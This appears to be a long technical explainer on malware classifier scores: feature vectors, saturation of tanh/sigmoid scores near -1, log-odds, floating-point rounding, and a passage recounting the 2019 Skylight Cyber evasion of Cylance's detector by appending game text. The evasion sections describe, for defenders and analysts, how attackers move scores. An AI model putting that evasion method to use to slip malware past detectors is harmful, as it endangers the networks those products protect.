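# Confidence saturation in malware classifiers: reading, testing and using near-certain scores

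## How a malware classifier turns a file into a score

A malware classifier is a program that takes in a file and returns a number for how likely the file is to be malicious. Antivirus products use classifiers to decide, in a fraction of a second and usually before a program first runs, whether to let it run. An older method is the signature, a rule that an analyst writes to match one known piece of malware or a small family of them. But there is so much new software that products keep encountering files for which nobody has written a rule. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023) cites counts of more than 400,000 new malicious programs a day in 2022. Harmless software is just as varied. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) cites a finding that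 94% of the applications on a sample of 100 million machines were unique to one machine. With machine learning, developers don't need to write a rule for each file. They collect a large number of files already labelled malicious or benign, and a training procedure fits a model that separates the two groups by their measurable properties.

The score lies in a fixed range. Research papers mostly use 0 to 1, with 1 for malicious. On the scale used here, -1 is most malicious and +1 is most benign. Many files score extremely close to one end. How strongly a score of -0.99999999 indicates malware depends on the steps that produced it, even though the number looks close to proof.

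### From program file to feature vector

Most of the classifiers discussed here rely on static analysis, which measures a file as it lies on disk without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in an isolated virtual machine and records what it does. That gives more direct evidence, but Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) point out in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* that it needs a lot of computing power and that some malware can detect the virtual machine and hold back its harmful behaviour. When Dambra and colleagues compared the two on 67,000 malicious files from 670 families, static features did better, partly because some behaviour never appeared in the recordings. Adding dynamic features to the static ones improved the results only marginally.

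Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file begins with an old header kept for compatibility. The file then has headers with the information Windows needs to load the program, a table of sections, and the sections themselves, which hold code, text, icons and other data. Some files also have extra bytes at the end, which the Windows loader ignores.

A parser reads this structure and records measurements called features. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) provides such features for 1.1 million Windows files and prints the entry for one of them. The file is 33,334 bytes long and has a timestamp from April 2013. It imports 41 functions from Windows libraries, exports none, and has no digital signature and no resources such as icons or menus. Its code section has an entropy of 6.37 bits per byte. Entropy measures how evenly the byte values are spread; the maximum is 8, and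 compressed or encrypted data comes close to it. The parser also counted 170 printable strings, none of them web addresses.

A model needs the same number of inputs for every file, so software converts the measurements into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. File size can go in more or less as it is. Function names are harder because there is no limit to the possible names. Anderson and Roth use hashing, in which a formula assigns each pair of library and function to one of 1,024 slots, so the imports take up 1,024 positions however many there are. Two unrelated functions can end up in the same slot. The whole vector had 2,351 numbers in 2018. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced the current version, which has 2,568, and 88 of the features behind it record errors and warnings from the parser. These are useful because malware often parses badly, especially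 when it has been packed (compressed so that it unpacks itself when it runs).

Dambra and colleagues instead gave each common string its own yes/no feature. They extracted about 106 million strings and kept the 10,402 that appeared in more than 1% of files. With either method, the model receives only the vector, so two programs that do quite different things will get the same score if their vectors match.

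### A toy classifier with four features

The simplest model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The table below does this for four measurements from the EMBER file. The weights are invented and the dataset has no label for the file, so the score is not evidence of whether the real program is malicious.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting constant | – | – | -5.0 |
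| Entropy of the code section | 6.4 | +1.5 | +9.6 |
| Number of imported functions | 41 | -0.1 | -4.1 |
| No digital signature (1 = true) | 1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| No resources (1 = true) | 1 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| **Raw sum, $z$** | | | **+4.0** |

$z$ has no fixed range. With different weights or more features, it could be 30 or -200. Under the usual training method, $z$ is the model's estimate of the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the odds that the file is malicious. The odds are the probability that the file is malicious divided by the probability that it is benign. A $z$ of 4.0 means odds of $e^4$, or about 55 to 1.

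A squashing function then presses $z$ into a fixed range. The logistic function, also called the sigmoid, turns it into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 0.982$$

For a scale from -1 (malicious) to +1 (benign), the matching formula uses the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at -1 and +1:

$$s = 1 - 2p = -\tanh(z/2) \approx -0.964$$

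To act on this number, the product needs a threshold, the score at which its verdict changes. If it blocks every file that scores -0.9 or lower, it blocks this one. If the same file had a valid signature, $z$ would fall to 2.0 and the score would be -0.76, so the file would pass.

The score flattens near the ends of its range, an effect called saturation. If another feature adds 4.0 to the original sum, the score goes from -0.964 to -0.9993, a change of only 0.035, although the first 4.0 moved it from 0 to -0.964.

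### Three kinds of model

Real classifiers replace the table with a much larger model. The main difference is that one feature's effect can depend on the others. For example, a missing signature might affect the score a lot in a packed file but very little in other files.

**Neural networks on extracted features.** Saxe and Berlin (2015), in *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features*, describe a detector built at the security company Invincea. Its input is 1,024 numbers, in four groups of 256 that cover byte patterns, imports, strings and header fields. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and adds a constant. Between layers, a function treats negative and positive values differently. Without it, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum like the toy model's. The last layer produces a single $z$, and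 the logistic function turns it into a score. In tests on random splits of the data, the network caught 95.2% of malware while flagging 0.1% of benign files. The detection rate fell to 67.7% when Saxe and Berlin trained the network on older programs and tested it on newer ones. Cylance's commercial detector, whose score researchers manipulated in 2019, also uses extracted features.

**Neural networks on raw bytes.** Raff and colleagues built MalConv to avoid hand-made features, partly because malware often breaks the rules of the file format and is awkward to parse. MalConv takes in up to about two million bytes, with shorter files padded and longer ones cut off. It replaces each byte with eight numbers learned in training, because byte 65 is not meaningfully closer to byte 66 than to byte 200. It then applies 128 filters, which detect patterns, to successive stretches of 500 bytes and keeps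 only each filter's strongest response from anywhere in the file. Averaging the responses would almost hide a small malicious part inside a large ordinary program. The final layers combine the 128 responses into one number. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) describes both MalConv and a deeper network of this type as ending in a sigmoid. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) recounts developers' later move to transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

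**Sums of decision trees.** A decision tree is a branching series of yes/no tests, such as whether the entropy exceeds 7 or whether there are more than 20 imports. Each path ends in a leaf that holds a small positive or negative number. Training adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones leave. Anderson and Roth's baseline has 100 trees with 31 leaves each, and the EMBER2024 baseline has 500 trees with 64 leaves each. A file lands in one leaf per tree, and $z$ is the total of those leaf values. A finished set of trees has a largest possible total, but that total can fall outside the score's range, so the logistic function converts $z$ to a score here too. A feature can change a lot without affecting $z$, then change it abruptly by crossing the cut-off in one test.

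The tree models look the most dated of the three, but they still perform well. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same data and ranked them on accuracy, stability over time, resistance to attack and speed. Trees on EMBER features came first overall. MalConv matched them on fresh test data, where both had an F1 score of 0.99. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed malware and false alarms. On files from later years, the trees' score fell to 0.78 and MalConv's to 0.52. The training set had about 600,000 files, all from 2017 or earlier, so the ranking may not apply to vendors' far larger private collections.

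In all three designs, the squashing function changes the units of $z$ without adding evidence. A score of -0.9999 means that $z$ was near 10, and whether the leaf values or weights should have added up to 10 depends on the training data.

### Thresholds and the two error rates

*Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) sets MalConv's threshold at 0.5, so a file with that probability or higher counts as malware. Vendors have good reason to use a stricter threshold, since raising it lowers the false positive rate, the share of benign files that the classifier flags. Raising it also lowers the true positive rate, or detection rate, which is the share of malicious files flagged. Anderson and Roth's baseline needs a threshold of 0.871 on its scale from 0 to 1 (-0.742 on the scale from -1 to +1) to keep false positives below 0.1%, and it then detects about 93% of malware. If the limit on false positives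 rises to 1%, it detects more than 98%.

Classifiers check so many files that cutting false alarms to a tenth can justify losing five percentage points of detection. Saxe and Berlin found that each computer on their customers' networks ran about five previously unseen programs a day. A company with 1,000 computers would therefore get about five false alarms a day at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about fifty at 1%. Each false alarm might block a program that somebody needs for work.

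Cost is another reason to keep false positives low. In the cost model of *Beyond the Hype* (2020), the average cost of handling a benign file rises in proportion to the false alert rate. The total weights that cost by the share of files that are benign, which on an ordinary network is nearly all of them. Vendors also have a reputation to protect, and *Security* (2018) observes that false positives attract much more bad press than missed malware. Joyce and colleagues accordingly say that many detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%.

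*Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes the usual practice as picking a target rate and moving the threshold until the model meets it. This does not always work. The paper reports that a deployed detector kept flagging 58 harmless Office documents through several versions of the model. Their scores were so far towards the malicious end that a threshold lenient enough to pass them would have passed almost everything else.

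### Evasion and what the attacker knows

Evasion means changing a malicious file so that the classifier passes it while the file still works. Keeping the file working makes evasion harder, because the attacker has to edit a real program rather than write new numbers into the feature vector, and many edits would break it.

The difficulty of the task depends on what the attacker knows, and researchers usually distinguish three levels. In the white-box case, the attacker has the model's structure and all its weights, and can calculate how any change would move $z$. In the toy example, this attacker could read from the table that a signature changes $z$ by 2.0.

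An attacker who knows only the features would know that signatures matter, but not how much. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, calls this limited knowledge, or gray-box. The attacker could train a substitute model on other data, attack that model, and check whether the results carry over to the real target.

An attacker who sees only verdicts can submit files and check whether the product blocks them. This is a black-box attack, but authors use the term loosely. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), the black-box attacker knows the type of features the detector uses and can also get its score. Anderson, in *Bot vs. Bot*, a conference talk on evading static classifiers, ranks an attacker who gets scores as more dangerous than one who gets only "good" or "bad".

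Suppose an edit lowers the toy file's $z$ from 4.0 to 3.2. The score moves from -0.964 to -0.922, which is below the threshold of -0.9, so the product still blocks the file. Someone who can see the score, and not just the verdict, learns that the edit helped and by how much. This is why Anderson advises vendors to limit who can see scores.

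## How to read a score near -1

Cylance's commercial detector scores files from -1 to +1. According to BlackBerry's *Cylance Engine Integration Guide* (2024), a manual for developers who connect the engine to their own software, a negative score means a file is potentially bad, and the size of the number is the engine's confidence in that. The guide describes a score of -0.6, for example, as 60% confidence that the file is bad. It suggests that developers treat files scoring below -0.6 as malware, those from -0.6 to 0 as suspicious, and those above 0 as safe. The score measures confidence, not harm, so a program that shows unwanted adverts could score closer to -1 than one that wipes the disk.

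### Two readings of -0.6

On the toy classifier's version of the scale, $s = 1 - 2p$, a score of -0.6 means 80%. Rearranging the formula gives the probability that the file is malicious:

$$p = \frac{1-s}{2}$$

This is a straight-line conversion: -1 becomes 1, 0 becomes 0.5, and +1 becomes 0. A score of -0.6 becomes 1.6/2, or 0.8.

BlackBerry's 60% doesn't work as an ordinary probability. A file that is 60% likely to be bad is 40% likely to be good, so the same rule would give it two scores, -0.6 and +0.4. A score of 0 would mean that the file had no chance of being bad and no chance of being good. The 60% could instead be the difference between the two probabilities. For example, a file with an 80% chance of being bad and a 20% chance of being good has a difference of 60 percentage points. BlackBerry may have meant this, or may have meant only that larger numbers deserve more trust.

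We can't work out by algebra whether 60% or 80% is correct, and both could be wrong. To find out, someone has to collect files that scored about -0.6 and count how many were malicious. This tests calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency, and a later section explains how to do it. Until then, the score can be used to rank files and reach a verdict, but it can't be read as a specific probability.

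The choice of reading matters less near the end of the scale. At -0.99999999, BlackBerry's reading gives odds of about 100 million to one, and the straight-line reading gives about 200 million to one. That factor of two is small when the true odds could be a thousand to one. The calculations below use the straight-line conversion because it matches the tanh formula. The resulting probabilities and odds are implied by the score, and nobody has yet checked them against real files.

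Scores from the same product appear on several scales. BlackBerry's management console page, *Cylance score*, uses -1000 to 1000, with unsafe files at -600 and below. Dell, whose security suite includes the Cylance score, uses -1000 to 1000 in the status file and -100 to 100 in the console. *Unsafe and abnormal files*, from the product's current owner, Arctic Wolf, reverses the scale. Files from 60 to 100 are unsafe and files from 1 to 59 are abnormal, so the worst score is +100. Arctic Wolf also warns that a file's label sometimes doesn't match its displayed score, because new findings can arrive after the first detection.

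Converting scores to whole numbers removes most of the detail near -1. If the software rounds to the nearest step, a console that runs from -100 to 100 shows -100 for every score below -0.995. The conversion also makes the exact boundaries more important. Hardly any file lands exactly on a boundary when scores have eight decimals, but -60 on the console covers a range of scores, and developers have to decide which side of the boundary it belongs on. BlackBerry's suggested verdicts classify files at exactly -0.6 and exactly 0 as suspicious, while the engine's monitoring counters classify the first as malicious and the second as benign. Palo Alto Networks' *Cylance Protect v2*, a guide to linking the product to another security platform, classifies -60 as malicious and 0 as suspicious.

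### Scores of exactly -1.0

An exact -1.0 may not come from the model. The engine can hold lists of SHA-256 hashes, which are fingerprints calculated from a file's full contents. It gives -1.0 to a file whose hash is on the restricted list and +1.0 to one on the allowed list, without running the model. BlackBerry also distributes centroids, which adjust the classification of a group of files between engine updates. A centroid entry holds a set of feature values and a radius, so it presumably covers files whose features lie within that distance of those values. One sample entry is named after Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from Windows. A file that matches a centroid for malicious files also gets exactly -1.0.

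The engine's reply has a "Determinant" field that reveals where the score came from:

| Determinant | Origin of the score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MODEL | The machine-learning model calculated it | Anywhere from -1.0 to +1.0 |
| BLACKLIST | The file's hash is on the restricted list | Always -1.0 |
| BLACKCENTROID | The file matched a centroid for malicious files | Always -1.0 |
| WHITELIST or WHITECENTROID | The matching cases for benign files | Always +1.0 |
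| PARSER, ABORT or CONFIG | The analysis failed or stopped early | Not a number |

Another field, "Classifier", can show that the verdict came from a human analyst or from a third party.

A -1.0 from a list is often better evidence than a score from the model, since somebody may have examined that exact file. But the model didn't produce it, so it can't be used to predict how the model would score a slightly different version. Studies of how far scores move should therefore exclude all results whose Determinant is not MODEL.

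A score marked MODEL may still be exactly -1 or +1. In BlackBerry's sample replies, the model gives several program files a score of +1.0. The tanh curve approaches 1 but never reaches it, so if the engine uses a similar curve, the software must have rounded the score, either while calculating it or when printing it.

The engine scores each file in an archive, such as a zip file, separately and reports the lowest score as the overall one. An archive with 200 harmless documents and one blocklisted program therefore gets -1.0, and only the individual results show which file caused it.

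### From score to log-odds

Odds are easier to compare than scores near -1. Since $p = (1-s)/2$ and $1-p = (1+s)/2$, the log-odds, $L$, follow directly from the score:

$$L = \ln\frac{1-s}{1+s} \qquad\text{and, in the other direction,}\qquad s = -\tanh(L/2)$$

The toy file provides a check. Its score was -0.964, and $\ln(1.964/0.036)$ is 4.0, the raw sum that the toy model started from.

| Score $s$ | Implied odds of malicious | Log-odds $L$ | Change in score per unit of $L$ |
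|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| -0.6 | 4 to 1 | 1.4 | 0.32 |
| -0.9 | 19 to 1 | 2.9 | 0.095 |
| -0.99 | 199 to 1 | 5.3 | 0.01 |
| -0.999 | 1,999 to 1 | 7.6 | 0.001 |
| -0.999999 | 2 million to 1 | 14.5 | 0.000001 |
| -0.99999999 | 200 million to 1 | 19.1 | 0.00000001 |

Each additional nine in the score multiplies the odds by ten and adds 2.3 to $L$, so $L$ is approximately 2.3 times the number of nines, plus 0.7. For eight nines, $L$ is about 19.1.

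The table also shows that the scale divides the evidence unevenly. BlackBerry's suspicious band, from -0.6 to 0, takes up 30% of the scale but covers only 1.4 units of log-odds. The malware band takes up 20% and covers everything above 1.4. Going from -0.99999999 to -0.99 changes the score by 0.01 and divides the odds by a million. In the middle of the scale, the same 0.01 changes the log-odds by about 0.02 and the odds by 2%.

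The last column is the slope of the curve, without its minus sign. Beebe (1993), in *Accurate Hyperbolic Tangent Computation*, gives the slope of $\tanh(x)$ as $\text{sech}^2(x)$, which is the same as $1-\tanh^2(x)$. In terms of the score, that is $1-s^2$. It is the slope per unit of the tanh function's own input, which here is $L/2$, so one unit of log-odds changes the score at half that rate:

$$\left|\frac{ds}{dL}\right| = \frac{1-s^2}{2} = \frac{(1-s)(1+s)}{2}$$

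Close to -1, the factor $1-s$ is almost 2, which leaves a slope of about $1+s$, the gap between the score and -1. At -0.99999999, both the gap and the slope are about 0.00000001. Each unit added to $L$ shrinks the gap to about 37% of its size, and each unit subtracted makes it about 2.7 times as large. The slope approaches zero because the score can't move beyond -1, so new evidence of malice can close only part of the remaining gap. Evidence against malice also has little visible effect at first, because a gap this small is still tiny after being multiplied by 2.7.

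These conversions assume that the detector squashes a single log-odds value, as the toy model does. BlackBerry attributes the engine's score to "complex mathematical models" and gives no formula. The names of its model files all begin with "Ensemble", the usual term for several models combined to produce one result. If such a system averages scores after squashing, the implied log-odds can be misleading. For example, if one model gives -0.99999999 and another gives -0.98, the average score is -0.99, which converts to 5.3, but the average of the two log-odds is 11.9. The formula still shows what a score would mean if it were a probability on this scale, but it can't recover the internal numbers of a system that works differently.

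### A file that takes 20 changes to pass

Suppose a file scores -0.99999999 and someone changes its features one at a time, with each change removing exactly one unit of log-odds. Real changes have unequal effects, and some have none, but equal steps make the behaviour of the scale easy to see.

| Changes made | Log-odds $L$ | Implied odds of malicious | Score | Suggested verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
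| 0 | 19.1 | 200 million to 1 | -0.99999999 | Malware |
| 5 | 14.1 | 1.3 million to 1 | -0.9999985 | Malware |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9,100 to 1 | -0.9998 | Malware |
| 13 | 6.1 | 450 to 1 | -0.996 | Malware |
| 15 | 4.1 | 61 to 1 | -0.968 | Malware |
| 17 | 2.1 | 8 to 1 | -0.78 | Malware |
| 18 | 1.1 | 3 to 1 | -0.51 | Suspicious |
| 19 | 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | -0.06 | Suspicious |
| 20 | -0.9 | 0.4 to 1 | +0.42 | Safe |

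All 20 changes have the same effect on $L$, but the first 13 move the score by 0.004 and the last seven move it by 1.41. Someone who watched only the score would wrongly conclude that the early changes did nothing and that the later ones found a weak spot in the model. The file would not have passed without the early changes. On a console that rounds to whole numbers between -100 and 100, the file would stay at -100 through the first 13 changes.

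The useful quantity here is the margin, the distance in log-odds between a file's score and the threshold. The threshold of -0.6 corresponds to an $L$ of 1.4, so this file starts with a margin of 17.7 and crosses with the 18th change. A file that starts at -0.99 has a margin of only 3.9 and crosses with the fourth. The two files look equally hopeless for an attacker on a display with a few decimals, but the first needs more than four times as many changes as the second.

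A log-odds margin of 17.7 may still be easy to erase. If a single change could remove ten units, two such changes would be enough. Only measurements on the actual model can show how much log-odds each change removes.

### Where the digits run out

Computers store a score with a limited number of significant binary digits, 24 in the common 32-bit format and 53 in the 64-bit format. In the 32-bit format, the next number above -1 is about -0.99999994, so software would store the example's starting score of -0.99999999 as exactly -1. The score would still be exactly -1 after the first of the 20 changes.

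Beebe worked out where this happens. The hyperbolic tangent can be written as

$$\tanh(x) = 1 - \frac{2}{1+e^{2x}}$$

As $x$ grows, the fraction shrinks until subtracting it no longer changes any digit the computer keeps, and from then on the computer returns exactly 1. Beebe puts that point at $x$ = 19.06 for 64-bit arithmetic and 8.66 for 32-bit arithmetic. His 32-bit figure counts only the 23 stored binary digits and leaves out the implied leading digit. With all 24 digits, his formula gives 9.01. *rten-vecmath 0.24.0* (Docs.rs), a mathematics library for machine-learning models, uses a cutoff of 9.02 for the same function.

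Since the input is $L/2$, a score on the scale from -1 to +1 turns into exactly -1 at a log-odds of about 18.0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 38.1 in 64-bit arithmetic. (The example file's log-odds of 19.1 is close to Beebe's 19.06 only by coincidence. In 64-bit arithmetic, that file is only halfway to the limit.)

A logistic score from 0 to 1 keeps fine detail near 0 but loses it near 1. Floating-point formats keep a fixed number of significant digits, and the zeros at the start of a small number don't use any up. The 32-bit format can therefore store 0.00000001 and 0.00000002 as different numbers, but if either is subtracted from 1, the result is stored as exactly 1. If 1 means malicious, the score loses detail for the most confidently malicious files, rounding to exactly 1 at a log-odds of about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic and 37 in 64-bit, but keeps it for confidently benign files. A developer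 can reverse this by storing the probability that the file is benign, as long as the software calculates it directly from $L$ and doesn't subtract a rounded score from 1. A score from -1 to +1 loses detail at both ends because neither end is at zero.

Formats with fewer digits reach the limit much sooner. In *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025) studied models that score documents for their relevance to a search query. Many developers run such models in 16-bit formats to save time and memory. In one of these formats, BF16, the nearest number below 1 is 0.99609375. For one query, several documents scored exactly 1, and a long run of others scored 0.99609375. When Yang and colleagues kept the model in BF16 but did the final squashing step in 32-bit arithmetic, the top five documents had five different scores, from 0.99948 down to 0.99914.

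Developers can avoid the problem by logging the log-odds. A model's owner can record the raw sum before the squashing step, and 32 bits are enough for a number like 19.1138. Converting the score to a higher-precision format after squashing doesn't restore the lost digits. Customers who receive only the score can apply the formula for $L$ to it, but they need every digit. A score of -0.99999999 could stand for any log-odds from 18.7 to 19.8, and -1.000 means only that the log-odds are 8.3 or more. A score of exactly -1 from the model should go into the log as "at least" the relevant limit, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero. The same log entry should include the Determinant and the model version, because a jump in log-odds may only reflect a change to a list or the model.

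### The argument that saturation is harmless

One could object that none of this affects what a detector does, because log-odds are just another way of writing the score. The squashing function is strictly monotone, so a file with higher log-odds of malice always has a score closer to -1, however small the difference. Each threshold on the score therefore matches exactly one threshold on the log-odds, as a score of -0.6 matches log-odds of 1.4. The detector flags the same files with either threshold, so its detection rate and false positive rate are the same.

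The objection is right for exact arithmetic and a fixed threshold. A product that uses the score only to block everything below -0.6 is unaffected by saturation. Rounding doesn't change this, because -0.6 is on a steep part of the curve, far from the region where rounding makes different scores identical.

The objection covers only the order of files, but people also use scores to judge distance. An analyst who sees a file go from -0.99999999 to -0.996 might reasonably call the detector stable, although the file has lost 13 of its 17.7 units of margin. The verdict hasn't changed, so the objection still holds within that limit. Methods that estimate a feature's importance from small changes in the score have a similar problem, discussed in the section on measuring feature changes.

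Rounding breaks the argument's main assumption, that the function is strictly monotone, because a file with more evidence can get the same rounded score as a file with less. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* when they tested whether an image classifier's confidence could separate its correct answers from its mistakes. Storing the model's raw outputs with 16 bits to save disk space made the results much worse, because high confidence values rounded to exactly 1. Going back to the standard 32 bits did not fully solve the problem.

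The effect was largest for a vision transformer, a large and very confident type of network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With 32 bits, rounding errors affected about 82% of the images. Jaeger and colleagues measured how well the confidence values separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The result was 69.3 with 16 bits, 85.9 with 32 and 94.9 with 64. Rounding did not affect the network's accuracy, which was 98.76%, but it made the confidence values much less useful for finding the few wrong answers. In a smaller and less confident network, rounding at 32 bits made hardly any difference. The arithmetic is the same in a malware detector as in these image classifiers, but how often the detector has the problem depends on how many of its files go past the limit.

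Ties can also distort comparisons between models. In the search experiments, one model appeared to beat another by 75.0 to 74.5 on a measure of ranking quality when all calculations were in BF16. When Yang and colleagues averaged the results over every possible order of the tied documents, the first model scored 68.4 and the second 74.2. The test software had broken ties by the documents' original order in the dataset, which tended to put the relevant ones first. A malware detector could get the same kind of undeserved advantage if it is tested on a list with all the malicious files at the top.

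Yet Yang and colleagues also defend a version of the harmlessness argument. They claim that if the log-odds come from a 16-bit model, ranking by raw log-odds has no advantage over ranking by 32-bit logistic scores. Their proof relies on the logistic curve's slope never exceeding 1/4, so two scores can differ by at most a quarter of the difference in their log-odds. From this they conclude that two scores can merge only if their log-odds differ by less than about 0.0000004, which is too small a difference for 16-bit numbers to express except very close to zero.

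The conclusion doesn't follow. A maximum slope limits how far apart two scores can be, but ruling out ties requires a minimum slope, and the slope falls towards zero near the end of the curve. For example, log-odds of 20 and 30 are both exact 16-bit numbers, but both become exactly 1 as 32-bit logistic scores. The mistake doesn't affect the search query that Yang and colleagues print, because the highest score there is 0.99948, or a log-odds of about 7.6, where neighbouring 16-bit values still produce different scores.

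Malware scores can go much further, as the file at 19.1 shows. If a 32-bit detector returns exactly -1 for a thousand files, an analyst can't use the score to decide which to examine first, and no threshold can separate them. The section on thresholds explains how to handle such groups.

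## How the Cylance score was moved in 2019

In July 2019, two researchers in Sydney, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, changed the Cylance detector's verdict on hundreds of malicious files by adding the same text to each one. They removed nothing from the files, so the malicious code stayed intact and still ran. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), published by Skylight Cyber, the company they led, describes the model's structure and gives scores from before and after the change. This makes it the best-documented public case of outsiders moving a commercial malware score.

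They targeted CylancePROTECT, which protects company computers. BlackBerry had bought its maker earlier that year. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Ashkenazy chose it because it was easy to obtain and relied on machine learning more heavily than most rivals. The project, including the write-up, took about a week.

### From 7,000 features to one number

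Cylance shipped the model with the product, so every customer had an encrypted copy. Skylight recovered the model and could then score any file and study how the model computed the score. This made Ashkenazy and Zini white-box attackers, although Cylance had never published the model.

As Skylight described it, the engine first parses a program file and records its properties, such as the number of sections and whether the checksum is correct. It then compares each property with known values. For example, it checks the file's timestamp against 3,523 date ranges. Each match raises or lowers one or more numbers in the feature vector. The finished vector holds 7,000 numbers.

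Three matrices, or grids of weights, turn the vector into a score. The first reduces the 7,000 numbers to 256, the second turns those into another 256, and the third produces a single number. After each multiplication, the engine applies tanh or a sigmoid. These sizes imply about 1.86 million weights, 96% of them in the first matrix.

Skylight guessed that the matrices were a simplified copy of a larger neural network, made to save computing time. But an ordinary network with two hidden layers consists of the same operations, so they may not have been a copy. Cylance's founder and chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, put the number of features at 4 million in Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). Both numbers could be right if Cylance selected the 7,000 from a larger pool, as Skylight supposed.

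### The centroid override

The matrices did not always have the last word. After they produced a score, the engine compared the file with a few dozen centroids. For this it used a second feature vector, with each value centred on zero and kept between -3 and +3. It then calculated the Euclidean distance

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - c_i)^2}$$

where $x_i$ are the file's values and $c_i$ are the centroid's. An identical file has a distance of 0. If the distance was below a set limit, the centroid's verdict replaced the model's. Skylight suspected that Cylance had added centroids to correct mistakes quickly, without retraining the model.

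Ashkenazy and Zini considered making malware look like a file on the allowed list, but soon gave up because the distance depends on thousands of features, some of them very hard to change in a working program. They noticed, though, that one centroid on the list had the name of a popular online game. They guessed that Cylance had first added the centroid to stop false alarms on the game, and had later retrained the main model to recognise the game as benign. If so, the model might have learned to give the game's features too much weight.

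One of the researchers' results suggests that the weakness was in the model itself. After they added text from the game, a malicious file scored +0.9998944. According to BlackBerry's 2024 guide, a file that matches a benign centroid scores exactly +1.0. If the 2019 engine worked the same way, the malicious file's score came from the model's matrices, and the centroid only helped the researchers find the weakness.

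### Why a game's text counted as benign evidence

The engine looked up every text string from the file in a large table, and each match changed the feature vector. It did not check whether the program ever used the string, so a string had the same effect in malware that only contained it as in a game that displayed it.

Training would explain why the score moved toward benign. If nearly every training file that contains a certain string is benign, the model makes fewer errors by treating the string as a sign of a benign file. It could learn that the string is weak evidence only from malware that also contains it, and malware authors had no reason to include a game's text until doing so helped them evade a detector. Permeh conceded to Vice that, in learning the attributes of good files, "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that".

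In *Adversarial ML*, Slawinski and Fu of BlackBerry Cylance call such properties "snow features". The name comes from an image classifier that recognises wolves largely by the snow around them, because its training photographs of wolves usually had snow in them. Snow helps the classifier on similar photographs, but it isn't part of a wolf. Slawinski and Fu list certain strings, header information and file size as snow features for malware detectors.

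Many strings can have a large effect together even if each has a small one. If their contributions added up, 250 strings worth 0.05 units of log-odds each would supply 12.5 units. The real network is more complicated than a sum, but Skylight added about 60 kilobytes of text, which is enough to hold a great many strings. Skylight later reported that text from other games worked too, so the bias was not limited to one program.

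Ashkenazy thought false positives explained the bias. He told Vice that Cylance had been getting them on games and that it would be hard to remove the bias without bringing them back. Teaching a model to recognise popular programs reduces false alarms, but the model may learn features that anyone can copy.

### How far the scores moved

Skylight reported scores for a version of Mimikatz, the password-extraction tool, in which it had changed one byte. The file's score rose from -0.852764 to +0.9998944 after the addition. Vice reported scores for Mimikatz and for WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals and businesses in 2017, on the product's scale of -1000 to 1000. The table divides Vice's scores by 1,000 and converts both sets to log-odds.

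| File | Score before | Score after | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Log-odds removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimikatz, from Skylight | -0.852764 | +0.9998944 | 2.5 | -9.8 | 12.4 |
| Mimikatz, from Vice | -0.799 | +0.998 | 2.2 | -6.9 | 9.1 |
| WannaCry, from Vice | -1.000 | +0.545 | At least 8.3 | -1.2 | At least 9.5 |

In Skylight's Mimikatz test, the implied odds went from about 13 to 1 that the file was malicious to about 19,000 to 1 that it was benign, so the odds that it was malicious fell by a factor of about 240,000.

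This conversion assumes that the final step is a tanh curve and that its input is half the log-odds. Skylight's account fits the first part, since it mentions tanh and a score between -1 and 1, but nobody outside the company has confirmed the second. The assumption matters most at the benign end, where about 4.6 of the 12.4 units come from the stretch between +0.99 and +0.9998944, a change in score of less than 0.01. Similarly, the two final scores for Mimikatz, +0.998 and +0.9998944, look almost the same but are about three units apart. Skylight may have tested more than one version of the tool, which would also explain the different starting scores.

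Mimikatz's first score implies a 93% chance that the file was malicious, so it was not near -1. It was only 1.1 units of log-odds from the -0.6 threshold in BlackBerry's later guide. The addition removed 12.4 units, about ten times as much as was needed to cross that threshold. But the example file in the previous section, at -0.99999999, had a margin of 17.7 units. If it had also lost 12.4 units, its score would have become about -0.998, and the product would still have blocked it.

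WannaCry is therefore more relevant to saturated scores, but its starting log-odds are uncertain. If its score of -1000 was rounded to the nearest whole number, the log-odds were at least 8.3. However, the product's log seems to have dropped decimals, since it showed Mimikatz's -0.852764 as -852 rather than -853. In that case, only a stored score of exactly -1 could appear as -1000. If the model produced that score in 32-bit arithmetic, the log-odds were at least 18.0, and the added text lowered them by at least 19.2.

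WannaCry was famous by 2019, so its score of -1000 could also have come from a blocklist or a centroid, and the added text could have broken the match. The WannaCry result shows that the verdict on a file at the limit could change, but we can't tell how much log-odds the text removed without knowing where the first score came from.

### Ten common programs and 384 more

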